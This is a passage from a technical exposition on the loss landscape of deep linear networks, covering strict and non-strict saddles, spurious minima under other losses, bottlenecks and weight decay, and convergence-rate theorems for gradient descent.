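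Both earlier examples fit the criterion. With one hidden layer, the only pair is (2, 1), with the identity of size d_1 as its inner block and Σ_xy as its outer block. Both blocks have rank at least k, so no stationary point with r < k is tightened. In the three-weight network, r = 0 at every saddle. At (u, 0, 0), with u in the first layer, the pair (3, 2) has an inner block of 1 and an outer block of u, both of rank 1, so the pair is not tightened. At the origin, each pair has a block containing a zero weight, so all pairs are tightened.

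*Why a wrong choice of components is always strict.* If S contains a component with a smaller eigenvalue than one it omits, the middle layers already carry a signal for the inferior component. The network can replace that signal by changing only the first and last layers. Write K = W_L ··· W_2, K⁺ for its pseudoinverse, and Q for the rotation by φ from the inferior eigenvector towards the better one. Replace W_L by Q W_L and W_1 by

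W_1 + K⁺ (Qᵀ − I) A*.

At a stationary point, K has the same column space as A, so KK⁺ = P_S and the new product is Q P_S Qᵀ A*. This is the swapping path again, so the loss falls at second order regardless of the middle layers.

*Why non-strict saddles have few loss values.* They can occur only where S contains the r largest eigenvalues and r < k. By the subset formula, their loss must be

½(tr Σ_yy − λ_1 − ... − λ_r), for r = 0, 1, ..., k − 1.

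That makes k possible values of the loss, each the lowest that a map of its rank r can achieve. In the earlier example with ten components and a hidden layer of width 3, only three of the 176 stationary maps can belong to a non-strict saddle. Achour and colleagues also prove that with three or more layers, each of these k maps occurs at both strict and non-strict saddles.

The task with white inputs and A* = diag(2, 1) shows all the cases when the network has three layers of width 2:

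| W_1 | W_2 | W_3 | A | Loss | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | non-strict |
| 0 | I | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | strict |
| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | 2 | strict |
| diag(2, 0) | diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) | diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | non-strict |
| diag(2, 0) | I | diag(1, 0) | diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | strict |

In the third row, every layer blocks the larger component, and changing only the diagonal entries would lower the loss only at third order. Changing the off-diagonal weights lowers it faster, because they can rotate the component the network has already learned towards the larger one. In the fourth row, there is no better component to rotate towards, and the missing component has the three-weight loss ½(1 − uvw)² with u, v and w all at zero.

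### Which kind does training meet?

Some common starting points lead towards non-strict saddles, even though these saddles look rare because they need low ranks in several places at once. Three layers of rank r are enough to make a stationary point tightened, because whichever two layers we remove, at least one of the three remains in a block and limits that block's rank to r.

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, keeps the differences W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) − W_jW_jᵀ constant. If they are all zero at the start, the weights are *balanced* and remain so, and every layer has the same rank as A. With three or more layers, if a balanced run approaches a saddle whose map is the best of its rank, that saddle is therefore non-strict. Small random weights are nearly balanced because these differences are quadratic in the weights. Starting with small weights, which makes training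 pass from saddle to saddle, therefore also makes it more likely to approach the non-strict saddles that slow it down.

Wide layers can prevent this. Simon Du and Wei Hu proved in 2019 that gradient descent from standard random weights reaches a global minimum with high probability if the hidden layers are wide enough. In their proof, the product W_L ··· W_2 keeps full row rank throughout training, and Achour and colleagues conclude from this that gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddles. It encounters no strict saddles either, because with full row rank the stationarity condition for W_1 implies A = A*.

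### An experiment with Adam

To compare escape times, Achour and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network with 10 inputs, 4 outputs and hidden layers of width 10. Each run used 100 training pairs, with inputs and targets drawn independently from standard normal distributions. Any correlation between inputs and targets therefore came from sampling noise, which is enough to give Σ four positive eigenvalues.

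Achour and colleagues started every run near a saddle with the two largest eigenvalues in S. In 10,000 runs the saddle was strict, with three middle layers that transmitted the eight hidden directions not used by the learned components. In another 10,000 the saddle was non-strict because the middle layers blocked those directions. Random noise displaced each layer by about 10% of its norm. They trained the networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, using the default Keras settings. They defined the escape epoch as the first epoch at which the loss had fallen more than halfway from the saddle's value to the value for three components.

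In most runs, Adam quickly left the strict saddles but took many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones, as the histograms of escape epochs show. Near a non-strict saddle, the loss stayed level for so long that an observer could have mistaken the plateau for a global minimum.

Both groups started near the same end-to-end map, so the difference comes from how the layers factor it. The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The noise was proportional to each layer's norm, and the middle layers have a larger norm at the strict saddles, so the runs near those saddles also received larger perturbations. The non-strict saddles were also severe examples, with at least three layers blocking any new component. On the other hand, Adam was a fairly favourable choice of optimizer, since adaptive methods can escape saddles faster by rescaling the gradient noise, according to the literature review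 in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025).

### Can gradient descent get stuck for good?

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proved that if all saddles are strict, gradient descent with a random starting point and a small constant step size almost surely converges to a local minimum, unless the loss goes to minus infinity. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that form continuous families, as they do in linear networks.

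These theorems don't bound how long gradient descent takes. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) found fairly ordinary functions on which plain gradient descent needs exponential time, even from a natural random start. Adding small random perturbations reduces this to polynomial time. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) improved that guarantee, showing that the number of steps grows only polylogarithmically with the number of weights. But the guarantee is for reaching a point with a tiny gradient and no strongly negative curvature. A non-strict saddle meets both conditions, so an algorithm could stop at one and still satisfy the guarantee.

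Gradient flow can also converge to a non-strict saddle. In the three-weight network, if the weights start at (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1), they keep equal magnitudes and shrink towards zero forever. Such starting points are exceptional. From (−0.09, 0.1, 0.1), the difference v² − u² stays at 0.0019, so v and w cannot reach zero, and the flow escapes the saddle as u rises through zero.

Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, turned this observation into a theorem. They describe points near a saddle by their distance and direction from it, then study how the lowest-order term of the loss depends on direction. A path can converge to the saddle only along directions in which this term does not fall. Almost no starting point leads to the saddle if the term's stationary directions are isolated from one another and those in which it does not fall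 are all unstable. The origin of the three-weight network meets both conditions. For linear networks in general, they prove that the origin meets the instability condition whenever Σ_xy ≠ 0, but the stationary directions need not be isolated. They conjecture that almost every starting point avoids the saddle even when they are not.

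## Do other losses, narrow layers or weight decay create bad local minima?

Weight decay, even when weak, can create bad local minima in networks with three or more layers. Convex, differentiable losses do not create them if the network has no bottleneck. With a bottleneck, squared loss still has no bad local minima, but other convex losses can have them.

### Other losses

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. Laurent and von Brecht (2018) proved in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* that every local minimum is global for any loss that is convex and differentiable in the network's output. The proof requires the narrowest layer to be the input or the output, which holds for a classifier if every hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes. They assume nothing about the data.

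Let f(A) be the loss as a function of the end-to-end matrix A, and let G be its gradient with respect to A. For squared loss, G = (A − A*) Σ_xx. Since f is convex, A is a global minimum whenever G = 0, so it is enough to show that G = 0 at every local minimum.

Take two layers with d_1 ≥ d_0. At a local minimum, W_2ᵀG = 0 and G W_1ᵀ = 0. If the columns of W_1 are independent, the second equation implies G = 0. Otherwise, W_1 has rank below d_0 ≤ d_1, so some unit vector u satisfies uᵀW_1 = 0. For any vector w, adding a small multiple of w uᵀ to W_2 leaves the product W_2W_1 unchanged. As in the earlier proof for squared loss, comparing the stationarity conditions before and after this change gives G = 0.

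In a deeper network, the argument starts at the first layer j where the columns of W_j ··· W_1 become linearly dependent. Every later layer can then be perturbed in this way without changing A. Subtracting the stationarity conditions removes the later layers one at a time until only G is left. If the output is narrower than the input, the same argument works on the transposed network.

The proof uses convexity only in its last step. If f is not convex, a local minimum of the deep network still has G = 0, but A may be a saddle of f. The theorem also implies that the network has no local minima if no weights attain the infimum of the loss, as happens with cross-entropy when a linear map can classify every training example correctly with a margin.

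Differentiability is essential. Laurent and von Brecht's counterexample is a network with one input, fixed at 1, one hidden unit and two outputs x and y. The loss is

|x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1,

which has a minimum of −1 at x = 0, y = 1. Set the incoming weight to 0 and the outgoing weights to (1, 0). Both outputs are then zero, and so is the loss. If no weight changes by more than ¼, the second outgoing weight is at most a third as large as the first, so |y| ≤ |x|/3. The loss is now |x| − y, which is at least ⅔|x|, so the point is a spurious local minimum. Raising y means moving x as well, and the kink in |x| makes that cost more than it gains. With x² in place of |x|, the trap disappears: outgoing weights (1, ε) and an incoming weight δ smaller than ε give a loss of δ² − εδ, which is negative.

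The theorem holds only for linear networks. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that even slight nonlinearity creates spurious local minima in most cases.

### Narrow layers

A bottleneck of width k limits A to matrices of rank at most k. This set is not convex, as shown earlier with the midpoint of diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 1), so even a convex f can have several local minima on it. The proof above also fails, because G need not be zero at the best map the network can represent.

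Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, separated two reasons why a point can be stationary. It is *pure* if A is already a stationary point of f among the maps that the network can represent. Otherwise it comes from the parameterisation, meaning the way the weights multiply to give A. (They call such a point a "spurious critical point", which has nothing to do with a spurious local minimum.)

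The earlier task with white inputs and A* = diag(2, 1) has both kinds of stationary point. In a network with a hidden layer of width 2, only diag(2, 1) is pure, and the three saddles come from the parameterisation. With width 1, diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 1) are pure, because small moves within the set of rank-1 matrices don't change the loss at first order. The zero map still comes from the parameterisation, because moving from it towards diag(2, 0) lowers the loss at first order.

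If a stationary point is pure, every other way of factoring the same A is stationary too. Stationary points that are not pure lack this property, which is why they are saddles. Trager and colleagues prove that if A has rank below k and G is not zero, some weights arbitrarily close to the stationary point give the same A but have a nonzero gradient. If the stationary point were a local minimum, those nearby weights would be local minima too, because they have the same loss, and their gradient would have to be zero.

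For a convex differentiable loss, every spurious local minimum is therefore pure and has rank k. The network has a spurious local minimum exactly when f has one on the matrices of rank at most k, so neither the depth nor the widths of the other layers matter. Zhang had reached the same conclusion by reducing the deep network to two layers, and extended it to parallel linear networks whose outputs are added. These have no spurious local minima if their narrowest widths add up to at least the larger of the input and output widths.

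For networks with one output, Trager and colleagues show the stronger result that every stationary point with A ≠ 0 is a global minimum. When A ≠ 0, the product W_L ··· W_2 is a nonzero row vector, so the stationarity condition for W_1 gives G = 0.

The minima can still be disconnected. The weights that produce a given map of rank k form 2^b disconnected pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly k. The two branches of the hyperbola vw = 1 are an example with b = 1. But the loss is the same on every piece.

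### Why squared loss survives a bottleneck

If Σ_xx is invertible, the squared loss is, up to a constant,

½‖A Σ_xx^(1/2) − Q‖², with Q = A* Σ_xx^(1/2).

Multiplying A by an invertible matrix does not change its rank, so the task is to find the matrix of rank at most k closest to Q. Since QQᵀ = Σ, the singular values of Q are the square roots of the eigenvalues λ_i.

Trager and colleagues use an extension of the Eckart–Young theorem, the classical result on low-rank approximation. Let m be the smaller of d_0 and d_L, and suppose the m singular values of Q are positive and distinct. The stationary points of rank k are then the C(m, k) maps already listed. The number of negative Hessian eigenvalues at each is the number of pairs in which an omitted singular value is larger than a kept one, and only the map that keeps the k largest is a local minimum. For example, with three singular values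 and a bottleneck of width 1, keeping the largest gives no negative eigenvalues, keeping the middle one gives one, and keeping the smallest gives two.

This depends on measuring every error equally. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and let errors in the off-diagonal entries of A count c times as much:

f(A) = ½[(a_11 − 2)² + (a_22 − 1)² + c(a_12² + a_21²)].

Such a loss could arise if the training inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a false signal on an output that should be silent counted for more than an error of the same size on the other output. With c = 1, this is the earlier example, where diag(0, 1) is a saddle. Near diag(0, 1), the rank limit requires a_11 = a_12 a_21/a_22. To second order, the loss is therefore

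2 − 2a_12 a_21 + ½(a_22 − 1)² + ½c(a_12² + a_21²).

For c > 2, the terms in a_12 and a_21 cannot add up to less than zero, so diag(0, 1) becomes a spurious local minimum. Its loss is still 2, compared with 0.5 for diag(2, 0). Replacing the weaker component with the stronger one requires passing through maps with off-diagonal entries, and these entries now increase the loss.

For the target diag(a, 1), the same calculation shows that diag(0, 1) is a spurious local minimum whenever 1 < a < c. So every c above 1, however close to 1, creates spurious local minima for some target, even though f is convex and quadratic. By Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, a hidden layer of width 2 removes them.

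Trager and colleagues found the same fragility in the 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1. On this set, the squared distance to almost any target has three stationary points. After almost any linear change of coordinates, the equations for a stationary point have 39 complex solutions, and the number of real ones depends on the target. In random trials, Trager and colleagues found losses with several local minima.

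### A claimed counterexample for squared loss

The first version of *Learning Deep Models* (Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, 2018) contradicts this account. They state that squared loss can have a spurious local minimum if some pair of hidden layers p_1 < p_2 has d_0 > d_(p_1) and d_L > d_(p_2). They prove that for all other widths, every local minimum is global, whatever the data. They present the width condition as sharp and conclude that Lu and Kawaguchi could not have dropped the assumption that the target matrix has full rank.

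Different assumptions about the data do not explain the disagreement. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn's counterexamples use the identity as the input matrix and a target matrix without full rank. Trager and colleagues need only an invertible Σ_xx to reduce squared loss to low-rank approximation, which holds when the input matrix is the identity. Zhang's theorem has no conditions on the data. Both results therefore apply to the counterexamples, so at least one side must be wrong.

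The simplest counterexample has widths 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the target diag(0, 1). The weights are W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = 0 and W_3 = (1, 0)ᵀ, and the squared error is 1. Now move along the curve

W_1 = (1, t), W_2 = t², W_3 = (1, t)ᵀ.

The squared error becomes 1 − t⁴ + 2t⁶ + t⁸, which is 0.9999 at t = 0.1 and 0.973 at t = 0.5. The point is a non-strict saddle, not a local minimum.

Nouiehed and Razaviyayn missed this path because they checked only straight lines from the point. Along any such line, the error either rises at second order or, if W_2 stays at zero, does not change. This does not establish a local minimum, because the error can still fall along a curve. The descending curve changes W_2 much more slowly than the other two layers. A similar curve lowers the error in their second example, a three-layer network whose target has rank 2. Zhang's theorem that squared loss has no spurious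 local minima for any widths or data still holds.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. The penalty depends on how the layers factor A as well as on A itself, so the theorems above do not apply.

Three weights already show the problem. Let

F = (w_1w_2w_3 − 1)² + 0.1(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²).

At the origin, F = 1. Near the origin, the product of the weights is third order, so a small move away from it improves the fit only at third order, while the penalty rises at second order. F is greater than 1 at every other point within 0.25 of the origin, so the origin is a local minimum.

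To find the other stationary points, multiply the derivative with respect to each w_i by w_i. The results can all be zero only if the three weights have the same magnitude. If they are all equal to some w > 0, then

w⁴ − w + 0.1 = 0,

with roots near 0.100 and 0.964. (Flipping the signs of two weights gives copies of these points.) At 0.964 the loss is about 0.29, of which 0.28 is the penalty and 0.01 is the error in the fit. This is the global minimum. At 0.100 the loss is 1.001, and the point is a strict saddle on the ridge between the two minima.

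With weight decay of 0.1, gradient flow shrinks all three weights to zero if they start at 0.09, but they grow to 0.964 if they start at 0.11. Starting all three at 0.01 therefore prevents the network from learning anything, whereas without decay it would only make training slow.

With two layers, the origin remains a saddle under weak weight decay. The Hessian of (vw − 1)² + α(v² + w²) at the origin has eigenvalues 2α + 2 and 2α − 2, so the origin is a strict saddle for any α below 1. With α = 0.1, the loss has a minimum of 0.19 at v = w = 0.949. Near the origin, the fit and the penalty both change at second order, so a weak penalty does not outweigh the improvement in fit. With three or more layers, the fit changes only at third order or higher, so the penalty outweighs it close enough to the origin for any α > 0, which makes the origin a local minimum.

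Mehta and colleagues showed in 2018, using computational algebraic geometry, that regularisation can create spurious local minima in deep linear networks. Ziyin and colleagues later derived formulas for the global minima under weight decay and showed that the zero solution can be a spurious local minimum.

### The full classification with weight decay

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, found every stationary point of

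‖A − A*‖² + α(‖W_1‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²), for α > 0.

This is the squared loss with white inputs, up to the factor ½ and a constant. Each layer may have its own decay strength, but rescaling the layers reduces that case to a single strength α, the geometric mean of the layers' strengths. The analysis requires no condition on A* and covers all widths, except networks in which every layer has width one, like the three-weight example.

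Setting the gradient for each layer to zero gives

(W_L ··· W_(j+1))ᵀ (A − A*) (W_(j−1) ··· W_1)ᵀ + α W_j = 0.

Multiply this on the right by W_jᵀ, and multiply the equation for layer j + 1 on the left by W_(j+1)ᵀ. The first terms are now identical, so W_jW_jᵀ = W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1). Every stationary point is therefore balanced, and all layers have the same nonzero singular values. Each of these values w belongs to one singular value s of A*, and it satisfies the scalar equation

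w^(2L−1) − s w^(L−1) + α w = 0.

With white inputs, s² is an eigenvalue of Σ. The solution w = 0 means that the network has not learned the component. For a learned component, dividing by w^(L−1) gives

s = w^L + α/w^(L−2).

With two layers, this is s = w² + α, which has one positive solution if s > α and none otherwise. With three or more layers, the right-hand side becomes large both for small and for large w, and in between it has a minimum of

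s_c = ((2L − 2)/(L − 2)) · ((L − 2)α/L)^(L/(2L−2)).

A component with s below s_c cannot be learned at any stationary point. A component with s above s_c has two positive solutions, which merge when s = s_c.

Let r be the number of learned components. For three or more layers, the classification is as follows:

| Learned components | Solutions used | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| not the r largest | any | strict saddle |
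| the r largest | at least one smaller solution | strict saddle |
| the r largest | all larger solutions | local minimum |
| the r largest | at least one merged solution, the rest larger | non-strict saddle |

The table includes r = 0, so the origin is always a local minimum. A local minimum is global if, for each of the k largest components, its w minimizes (w^L − s)² + Lαw² over w ≥ 0. Otherwise it is spurious.

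A wrong choice of components still gives a strict saddle because the swapping path still lowers the objective. Rotating a learned component towards a stronger one improves the fit and leaves the norm of every layer unchanged, so the penalty stays the same. Adding a component is harder because its weights have to start from zero in every layer. While they are small, the penalty grows by more than the fit improves, as in the three-weight example.

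For A* = diag(2, 1), three layers of width 2 and α = 0.1, the threshold s_c is 0.31, so both components can be learned:

| Components learned | Loss with decay | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | spurious local minimum |
| second only | 4.29 | strict saddle |
| first only | 1.47 | spurious local minimum |
| both | 0.76 | global minimum |

The table uses the larger solution for each learned component. The first three maps gave only saddles without decay, but with decay training can stop permanently after learning one component or none.

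Chen and colleagues prove that non-strict saddles occur if and only if one of the k largest singular values of A* is exactly s_c, so at most k values of α produce them. For any other α, every stationary point is a local minimum or a strict saddle, and gradient descent from a random start almost always avoids the strict saddles. Weight decay therefore removes the non-strict saddles that make deep linear networks slow to train, but it can replace them with spurious local minima.

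Stronger decay can also reverse which minimum is spurious. In the three-weight example, solving the scalar equation for other values of α gives:

| Decay strength α | Origin | Larger solution |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.397 | spurious local minimum | global minimum |
| 0.397 to 0.472 | global minimum | spurious local minimum |
| above 0.472 | global minimum | does not exist |

At about 0.397 the two minima have equal loss, and at about 0.472 the larger solution merges with the smaller one into a non-strict saddle.

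With weight decay, the region from which gradient flow converges to the origin widens with depth. If every layer is a single weight and all the weights start at the same positive value, they shrink to zero whenever that value is below the smaller positive stationary point, which for weak decay is about (α/s)^(1/(L−2)). With s = 1 and α = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.001 for three layers and 0.42 for ten.

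## Does gradient descent reach a global minimum, and how fast?

With two layers, gradient descent with suitably small steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. With three or more layers it still converges, but the general theorems only guarantee that it reaches the best linear map of some rank, which may be too low for a global minimum. The speed depends on the widths and the starting weights. A wide network can train about as fast as ordinary linear regression, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with depth if the network is narrow.

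The absence of spurious local minima doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, or that it does so quickly. The weights could grow without bound, move along a continuous family of stationary points without settling, or converge to a saddle. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, gives the loss (vw + 1)² as an example of convergence to a saddle. If v and w start at the same positive value, gradient descent with small steps shrinks both toward zero, so they converge to the saddle at the origin even though vw = −1 would give zero loss. Gradient descent could also converge to a global minimum too slowly to be useful.

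### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow, the small-step limit of gradient descent, changes each layer at a rate equal to minus its gradient. With G = (A − A*) Σ_xx for the gradient with respect to A, this means

dW_j/dt = −(W_L ··· W_(j+1))ᵀ G (W_(j−1) ··· W_1)ᵀ.

Multiply this on the right by W_jᵀ, and multiply the equation for W_(j+1) on the left by W_(j+1)ᵀ. Both right-hand sides become

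−(W_L ··· W_(j+1))ᵀ G (W_j ··· W_1)ᵀ,

so the left-hand sides are equal too. Adding each side to its own transpose shows that W_jW_jᵀ and W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) change at the same rate. Their difference

D_j = W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) − W_jW_jᵀ

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. The loss enters only through G, so the law holds for any differentiable loss. Taking traces shows that the squared norms of any two layers also differ by a constant.

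### Why every run settles

Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the loss stays bounded, and A does too if Σ_xx is invertible. This alone does not bound the individual layers, since in the two-weight network v could go to infinity while w goes to zero and vw stays the same. The conservation law prevents this, because neither weight can grow without limit when w² − v² is constant and vw is bounded.

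Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extend this to matrices. In the product AAᵀ, replace W_1W_1ᵀ by W_2ᵀW_2 − D_1, and continue in the same way up the network. The result is

AAᵀ = (W_LW_Lᵀ)^L + terms of lower degree in the weights.

If W_L became very large, the first term would dominate and A would become large too. So W_L stays bounded, and so do the other layers, since their squared norms differ from that of W_L by constants.

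A theorem of Łojasiewicz completes the argument. Any bounded gradient-flow path on an analytic function, such as a polynomial, converges to a single stationary point. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) had already used the theorem to prove convergence at any depth, under extra conditions on the widths and the data. Bah and colleagues assume only that Σ_xx is invertible.

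### Which stationary point?

Chitour and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow reaches a global minimum for almost every data set and almost every starting point (the exceptions have zero volume). They called this the overfitting conjecture because, without a bottleneck, the network at that minimum computes the least-squares map, which can predict poorly on new data. They proved the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer.

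Bah and colleagues proved that, for any depth and from almost every start, gradient flow converges to weights whose end-to-end matrix has the lowest loss of any matrix of its rank. This is because all other stationary points are strict saddles, which gradient flow almost always avoids. With two layers every saddle is strict, so the end point is a global minimum. With three or more layers, the best matrix of too low a rank can correspond to a non-strict saddle, which the theorem does not rule out as an end point. For example, with A* = diag(2, 1), white inputs and three layers of width 2, the theorem excludes diag(0, 1) as an end point, but not diag(2, 0) or the zero map.

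Real training takes discrete steps, and these break the conservation law. If g_j is the gradient for layer j, a step of size η changes D_j by

η²(g_(j+1)ᵀg_(j+1) − g_jg_jᵀ).

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (2021), Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege showed that the total of these changes stays bounded if the step sizes meet certain conditions. They then recovered both of Bah and colleagues' conclusions for gradient descent, with the same gap for deeper networks, which they conjecture also reach a global minimum from almost every start. The 2025 blow-up argument by Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg fills part of this gap, but in November of that year Wendin and Altafini still warned that results for strict saddles might not hold for non-strict ones.

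### A fast rate from a good start

None of these theorems limits how long training takes. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved a rate for white inputs and networks without a bottleneck. Suppose that A* has full rank and smallest singular value σ. Any matrix of lower rank is then at least σ away from A*. They require the starting map to be closer than that by some margin c > 0:

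‖A − A*‖ ≤ σ − c.

A is rank-deficient at every saddle of such a network, so the initial loss is lower than the loss at any saddle. As long as the loss keeps falling, the singular values of A cannot drop below c.

They also require the weights to be nearly balanced, meaning that all the D_j are close to zero. In the exactly balanced case, each layer's nonzero singular values are the L-th roots of those of A, so no layer can block the gradient. The excess loss ℓ = ½‖A − A*‖² then satisfies

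dℓ/dt ≤ −2c^(2(L−1)/L) ℓ

under gradient flow, and it falls exponentially. For gradient descent, the number of steps needed to bring ℓ below ε grows only like log(1/ε), which optimization theorists call a linear rate. Training can fail if either condition on the start does not hold.

The closeness condition is strict. For A* = diag(2, 1), σ is 1 but the zero map is √5 ≈ 2.24 away from A*, so no start with very small weights meets it. With a single output, A* is a row vector and the zero map is exactly σ away, so a tiny random A meets the condition if it points even slightly towards A*, which happens about half the time.

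The constants are also very conservative. For A* = diag(2, 1), three layers and c = 0.5, the theorem allows a step size of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of e about every 180 million steps. In the paper's experiment on a gas-sensor data set, a three-layer network with one output converged in a few hundred steps when the starting weights had a suitable scale. With eight layers, few scales worked, and outside that range training did not converge within a million steps. Choosing A first and then dividing it evenly among the layers made both networks converge quickly at almost every scale.

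### Why narrow networks can take exponential time

Shamir studied networks with L layers, each a single weight. Under the standard Xavier initialization, the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are normally distributed, each has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so their product has an average absolute value of about 0.8^L. At 50 layers this is roughly 0.00001. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny, and the weights hardly move. Shamir proved that, with overwhelming probability, gradient descent needs a number of steps at least exponential in L, even for very large step sizes.

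Training is still slow if every weight starts near 1 and the target is −1. The weights first shrink, their product becomes exponentially small, and training stalls until one weight changes sign. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound on the training time, so training eventually finishes under mild conditions on the initial weights. The time could also grow exponentially with depth in experiments with up to eight layers of 25 × 25 matrices and the target −I.

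Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved the opposite for wide networks with independent Gaussian initial weights. They scale the output so that the untrained network preserves the length of an input on average. Their proof requires a hidden width at least proportional to the product of the depth, the number of outputs, the rank of the input data and the cube of its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ_xx. Under this condition, the number of steps is proportional to the condition number times log(1/ε), as in ordinary linear regression, and does not grow with depth.

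The proof tracks the network's predictions instead of its weights. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the predictions by approximately −ηP times their current error, where the matrix P depends on the products of the weight matrices above and below each layer. In a wide, randomly initialized network, these products nearly preserve the lengths of vectors, so every part of the error shrinks at a similar rate. Training finishes before the weights have moved far enough to change this.

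| Result | Network | Starting weights | Steps to come within ε of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | no bottleneck, white inputs | nearly balanced, loss below that of any rank-deficient map | proportional to log(1/ε) |
| Shamir | all widths 1 | independent with variance 1, or all near 1 with target −1 | at least exponential in L |
| Du and Hu | hidden widths at least proportional to L | independent Gaussian | proportional to log(1/ε), with no dependence on L |

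Shamir's theorem does not contradict Du and Hu's because they cover different widths. The results differ because a signal typically shrinks more through narrow random layers than through wide ones. A Gaussian layer of width d multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor with mean 1, but the logarithm of this factor has a mean of about −1/d. After L layers, the typical squared length has fallen to about exp(−L/d) times its initial value. For 100 layers, this ratio is below 0.0001 at width 10 and about 0.37 at width 100.

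*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) proves that Gaussian initialization can make training very slow when the network is narrow relative to its depth L. If every width is at most of order L^(1−γ) for some γ > 0, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays within 20% of the loss of the zero map for a number of steps exponential in L^γ. Gaussian initialization therefore needs a width nearly proportional to the depth. With random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, the required width does not depend on depth. Some width is still necessary. At width 1, orthogonal initialization sets every weight to 1 or −1, and Shamir points out that training may never converge if their product has the wrong sign.

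Arora and colleagues' theorem covers width 1, but it is consistent with Shamir's result. Their margin c cannot exceed the size of the starting product, which is about 0.8^L for Shamir's independent weights. The time bound contains 1/c^(2(L−1)/L), so it too grows exponentially with depth. Shamir's weights are also far from balanced.

### How one component grows

When the starting weights are small, training learns the components of the task one at a time. Take white inputs and a component of A* with singular value s, so that the corresponding eigenvalue of Σ is s². Suppose that the layers are balanced and aligned, so that each passes this component on with the same strength w and does not mix it with the others. The network has then learned a = w^L of the component. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = w^(L−1)(s − w^L), and therefore

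da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − a).

With one layer this is da/dt = s − a, so components that start at zero all reach half their final value at the same time, whatever their size. With more layers, growth also depends on how much of the component the network has already learned. For two layers, the equation is da/dt = 2a(s − a), and its solution is the logistic curve

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a_0 − 1) exp(−2st)),

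where a_0 is the starting value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found these curves in 2013. The component reaches s/2 at time log(s/a_0 − 1)/(2s), which is earlier for larger s. For A* = diag(2, 1):

| Starting value of both components | Larger component half learned | Smaller component half learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.00000001 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The time a component takes to rise from 10% to 90% does not depend on its starting value. It is 1.1 units for the larger component and 2.2 for the smaller one. A smaller start therefore lengthens only the wait before each rise, and it separates the two rises. From the smaller start in the table, the loss stays within 0.01 of 0.5, the loss at the saddle diag(2, 0), between about t = 5.4 and t = 6.9.

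More layers make the steps sharper. For L ≥ 3 and a small starting strength w_0 in each layer, the wait is about

1 / ((L − 2) s w_0^(L−2)).

With three layers and w_0 = 0.01, this is about 50 for s = 2 and 100 for s = 1. The smaller component then rises from 10% to 90% of its final value in about 2 units of time.

### From saddle to saddle

In 2021, Jacot and colleagues conjectured that this pattern is general, and that gradient flow from random weights near the origin passes from one saddle to the next, with the rank of A increasing each time. According to Achour and colleagues, two 2019 papers, by Saxe and colleagues and by Gidel and colleagues, had already proved under special assumptions about the data that networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn maps of gradually increasing rank.

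Later results establish parts of this sequence, but not the full sequence for random starts and general data. The classification of saddles gives the loss values that the plateaus can have. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves how long the first stage, the escape from the origin, lasts in networks with one output. From random weights of small scale ε, it takes a time of order log(1/ε) with two layers and ε^(−(L−2)) with three or more, as the formulas for a single component suggest. But with one output the zero map is the only saddle map, so there is no second saddle to reach.

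Training does not have to pass near saddles. Wendin and Altafini explain in their survey that a network that starts far from the origin learns all the singular values at the same time, and faster than one that starts near it. Du and Hu's wide networks behave this way.

### Random batches

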